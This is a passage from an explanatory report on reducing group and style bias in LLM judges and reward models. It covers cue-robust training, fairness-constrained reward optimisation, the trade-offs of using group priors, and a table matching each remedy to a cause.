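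With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, this training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier method for reducing sensitivity to style reached 83.5% but did better on the difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). The new method also made models less sensitive to changes such as paraphrasing and irrelevant text.

Srivastava and colleagues did not test author groups. But a developer can easily make exact ties for a stated label by taking two copies of the same paper and naming a different university on each. Exact ties are harder to make for dialect, because a translation can be clumsier than the original.

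#### Training against specific cues

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges and reward models to resist twelve cues, including length, confident tone, gender and race. To measure the effect of race, they put a statement such as "I am black" before the better of two answers. This reversed 18% to 55% of the verdicts that seven existing reward models had got right. They did not compare these statements with a neutral sentence, so some of the effect may come from adding an out-of-place remark rather than the mention of race.

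For training, GPT-4o wrote plausible but wrong answers that displayed a cue, and the evaluator learned to prefer a correct answer. The table shows how often cues reversed a correct verdict, and how often the evaluator was right on JudgeBench, a general test of judging.

| Evaluator | Reversed, ordinary training | Reversed, cue training | JudgeBench, ordinary training | JudgeBench, cue training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
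| Qwen 2.5 7B, LLM judge | 20.7% | 10.8% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 60.6% | 56.6% |

On three other general tests, both reward models improved slightly and the LLM judge got slightly worse. The judge got worse still when its training data contained as many cue pairs as ordinary pairs. Its score on one of those tests fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, and it was no more resistant to cues.

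The trained evaluators may also have overcorrected. Llama's reward model was right on 77.2% of ordinary pairs and 83.7% of pairs with a cue, but an evaluator that ignored cues should do about equally well on both. This one may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer, although the rewriting might also have made some pairs easier.

The same mistake would be more serious for race and gender. In the training data, the generated answers that emphasised an identity were always the worse ones, so an evaluator could learn that such statements signal poor work. Zhou and colleagues report post-training results only for all the cues combined, so results for race or gender could have worsened even though the combined result improved. Adding each identity statement to good and bad answers equally often would remove the risk of the evaluator learning to associate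 it with poor work.

### Constrain the differences between groups

Developers can instead add a fairness requirement to the training objective, as Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) do in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*:

training loss = preference loss + w × unfairness

The weight w rises during training for as long as the groups remain further apart than the developer allows. The result depends on how the developer defines unfairness. For a grader that passes or fails essays, the three definitions that Choi and colleagues use would mean the following:

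| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Every group has the same pass rate |
| Equalised odds | Good essays have the same pass rate in every group, and so do bad essays |
| Conditional parity | Groups have the same pass rate among students who share a permitted trait, such as age |

Choi and colleagues call conditional parity "counterfactual fairness". That term usually means that a person's result would stay the same if their group were different, which is closer to what a label swap tests.

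Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 essays from one group are good, and 40 of 100 from another. A perfect grader satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 20 points. To pass 50 essays from each group, it would have to fail ten good essays from the first group and pass ten bad ones from the second.

Equalised odds has its own drawback when the grader makes mistakes. If it passes 90% of good essays and 10% of bad ones in both groups, 93% of the first group's passes are deserved but only 86% of the second's, because a smaller share of the second group's essays are good. A university that relied on those results would have reason to trust the second group's passes less.

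Choi and colleagues used a simpler task, predicting employment from American survey data, to compare the constraints. The table shows the remaining difference between groups under each definition, where 0 is perfectly fair.

| Constraint in training | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.062 | 87.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.047 | 88.9% |
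| Equalised odds | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 88.4% |
| Conditional parity | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 88.4% |

Each constraint worked best on its own measure. The parity constraint left the difference in equalised odds almost unchanged, though that measure varied widely between runs. Accuracy did not fall.

The researchers also trained reward models on human preferences and used them to choose answers to questions about social groups. When a question gave too little information to answer, the models relied less on stereotypes than the original language model did. With a demographic parity constraint, for example, Gemma 2 2B's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8. Ordinary preference training may have caused some of the improvement, because the comparison didn't include a reward model trained without the constraint.

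In a reward model, these constraints concern how well the model matches people's choices for each group. If those choices are biased, the model can satisfy demographic parity by reproducing the bias equally well for every group. The method also requires a group label for each training example. Its guarantee is weakest for small groups, because halving the sampling error takes about four times as many examples.

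### Does ignoring the group make scores less accurate?

In Kelley's model, an evaluator that ignores a correct group prior loses information and so makes larger errors on average, but the increase is usually small. The table shows how much the typical error grows when the evaluator doesn't know the author's group and moves each reading towards the overall average instead of the group's average. The groups are the same size, and quality within each has a standard deviation of 1.

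| Reading error σ | Group averages one point apart | Group averages three points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 2% |

The objection is therefore strong when the evaluator reads poorly, the groups actually differ a lot and the aim is to predict quality. It matters little if the evaluator reads carefully, and it fails if the assumed group averages are wrong enough, because ignoring the group then makes the scores more accurate.

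Even a poor reader can often reduce error more by taking a second independent reading than by using the group label. With σ at 1 and group averages one point apart, a single reading plus the label has a typical error of 0.71, while two independent readings without the label have an error of 0.60. The two readings still do better when the averages are three points apart, with an error of 0.66.

Two readings by the same model may share mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the figures become 0.68 and 0.78, so the label helps more than a second reading only when the groups are far apart.

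A drop in measured accuracy can also be misleading. If human markers take 0.3 points off one group's essays for no good reason, a grader that corrects this will agree with them less. To tell whether the correction has made the grader worse, the developer needs new marks from people who don't share the bias.

### Read again when the group would decide

A developer can reserve the extra readings for papers whose result depends on the author's group. Suppose the group averages are 6 and 5, the reading error is 1 and the pass mark is 6. Under Kelley's equation, a paper from the stronger group passes with a reading of 6, but one from the weaker group needs a 7. About a fifth of all papers get a reading between 6 and 7, where the author's group decides the result.

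Sixteen independent readings would reduce the error to 0.25 and narrow that range to between 6 and 6.06. If the developer collects them only for the undecided fifth, the average is about four readings per paper instead of sixteen. The extra readings should come from different models or people where possible. A reference answer or a check of the paper's results may help more than another opinion. Comparing papers directly may also help, once the developer has removed the labels.

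### Keep the prior separate from the mark

A prediction about the author is sometimes useful in itself, for instance when a university is choosing students for a long course. The evaluator can then mark the work without seeing group labels, and a separate calculation can combine that mark with the average for the author's group. A report might show a mark of 7 for the essay and a predicted average of 6 for the student's later essays.

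Separating the mark from the prediction lets an examiner use the mark alone. An admissions officer can see which group the calculation used and how much weight it had, and the student can challenge either. Separation also makes it easier to avoid counting the group twice, because the mark contains no adjustment for it unless the grader inferred the group from the writing.

The evaluator should produce the mark and any prediction in separate requests, because the prediction may influence the mark if a model gives both in one reply. People who see the prediction may still lower their opinion of the essay, so it is better not to make a prediction unless someone needs one.

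### When style is part of the task

Training a grader to ignore a difference is a mistake if the task is meant to measure that difference. Standard grammar may be irrelevant in a science answer, but it is part of what an English test assesses. If a developer labeled pairs of English essays with and without grammar errors as ties, the grader would learn to ignore those errors.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and style are separable, which may not hold when a test assesses language itself. They support the assumption by showing that a simple classifier can often distinguish learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. They attribute the difference to style, but on a three-point scale, answers with the same score can also differ in quality.

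The boundary is unclear even for chatbot answers. Zhou and colleagues had to discard 11.9% of their generated training examples because they failed a check that the original answer was still better. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to make a worse answer look attractive without improving it, but it wrote a well-organised guide that was more useful than the answer that was supposed to be better.

One solution is to score content and language separately and train the grader to ignore style only when it scores content. The same essay should still get the same language score whoever wrote it. A stated name or university is never part of the writing, so removing it can't remove evidence of a skill the test measures.

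### Which remedy fits which cause?

| Cause of the error | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator responds to a stated name or university | Remove the label from every text | The model may recognise published work |
| A judge favours its own style | Change a few words, or use a different judge | Rewording can change quality, and the judge may still favour its own conclusions |
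| Training data contain few strong answers from a group | Add real or generated answers with checked scores | The grader may become too generous to weak answers from that group |
| A reward model mistakes style for quality | Train it on better and worse versions, and on true ties | True ties are hard to make when the cue is in the writing |
| A reward model matches people's choices less well for some groups | Add a fairness constraint | It needs group labels, and fairness definitions conflict |
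| Human marks are biased | Collect new marks from people who don't share the bias | Expert marking is expensive, and experts may share a bias against a dialect |
| The evaluator reads too poorly to decide | Get more evidence about borderline work | Extra readings cost money and may repeat the same mistake |
| Someone needs a prediction as well as a mark | Calculate and report the prediction separately | People may let it influence their view of the work |
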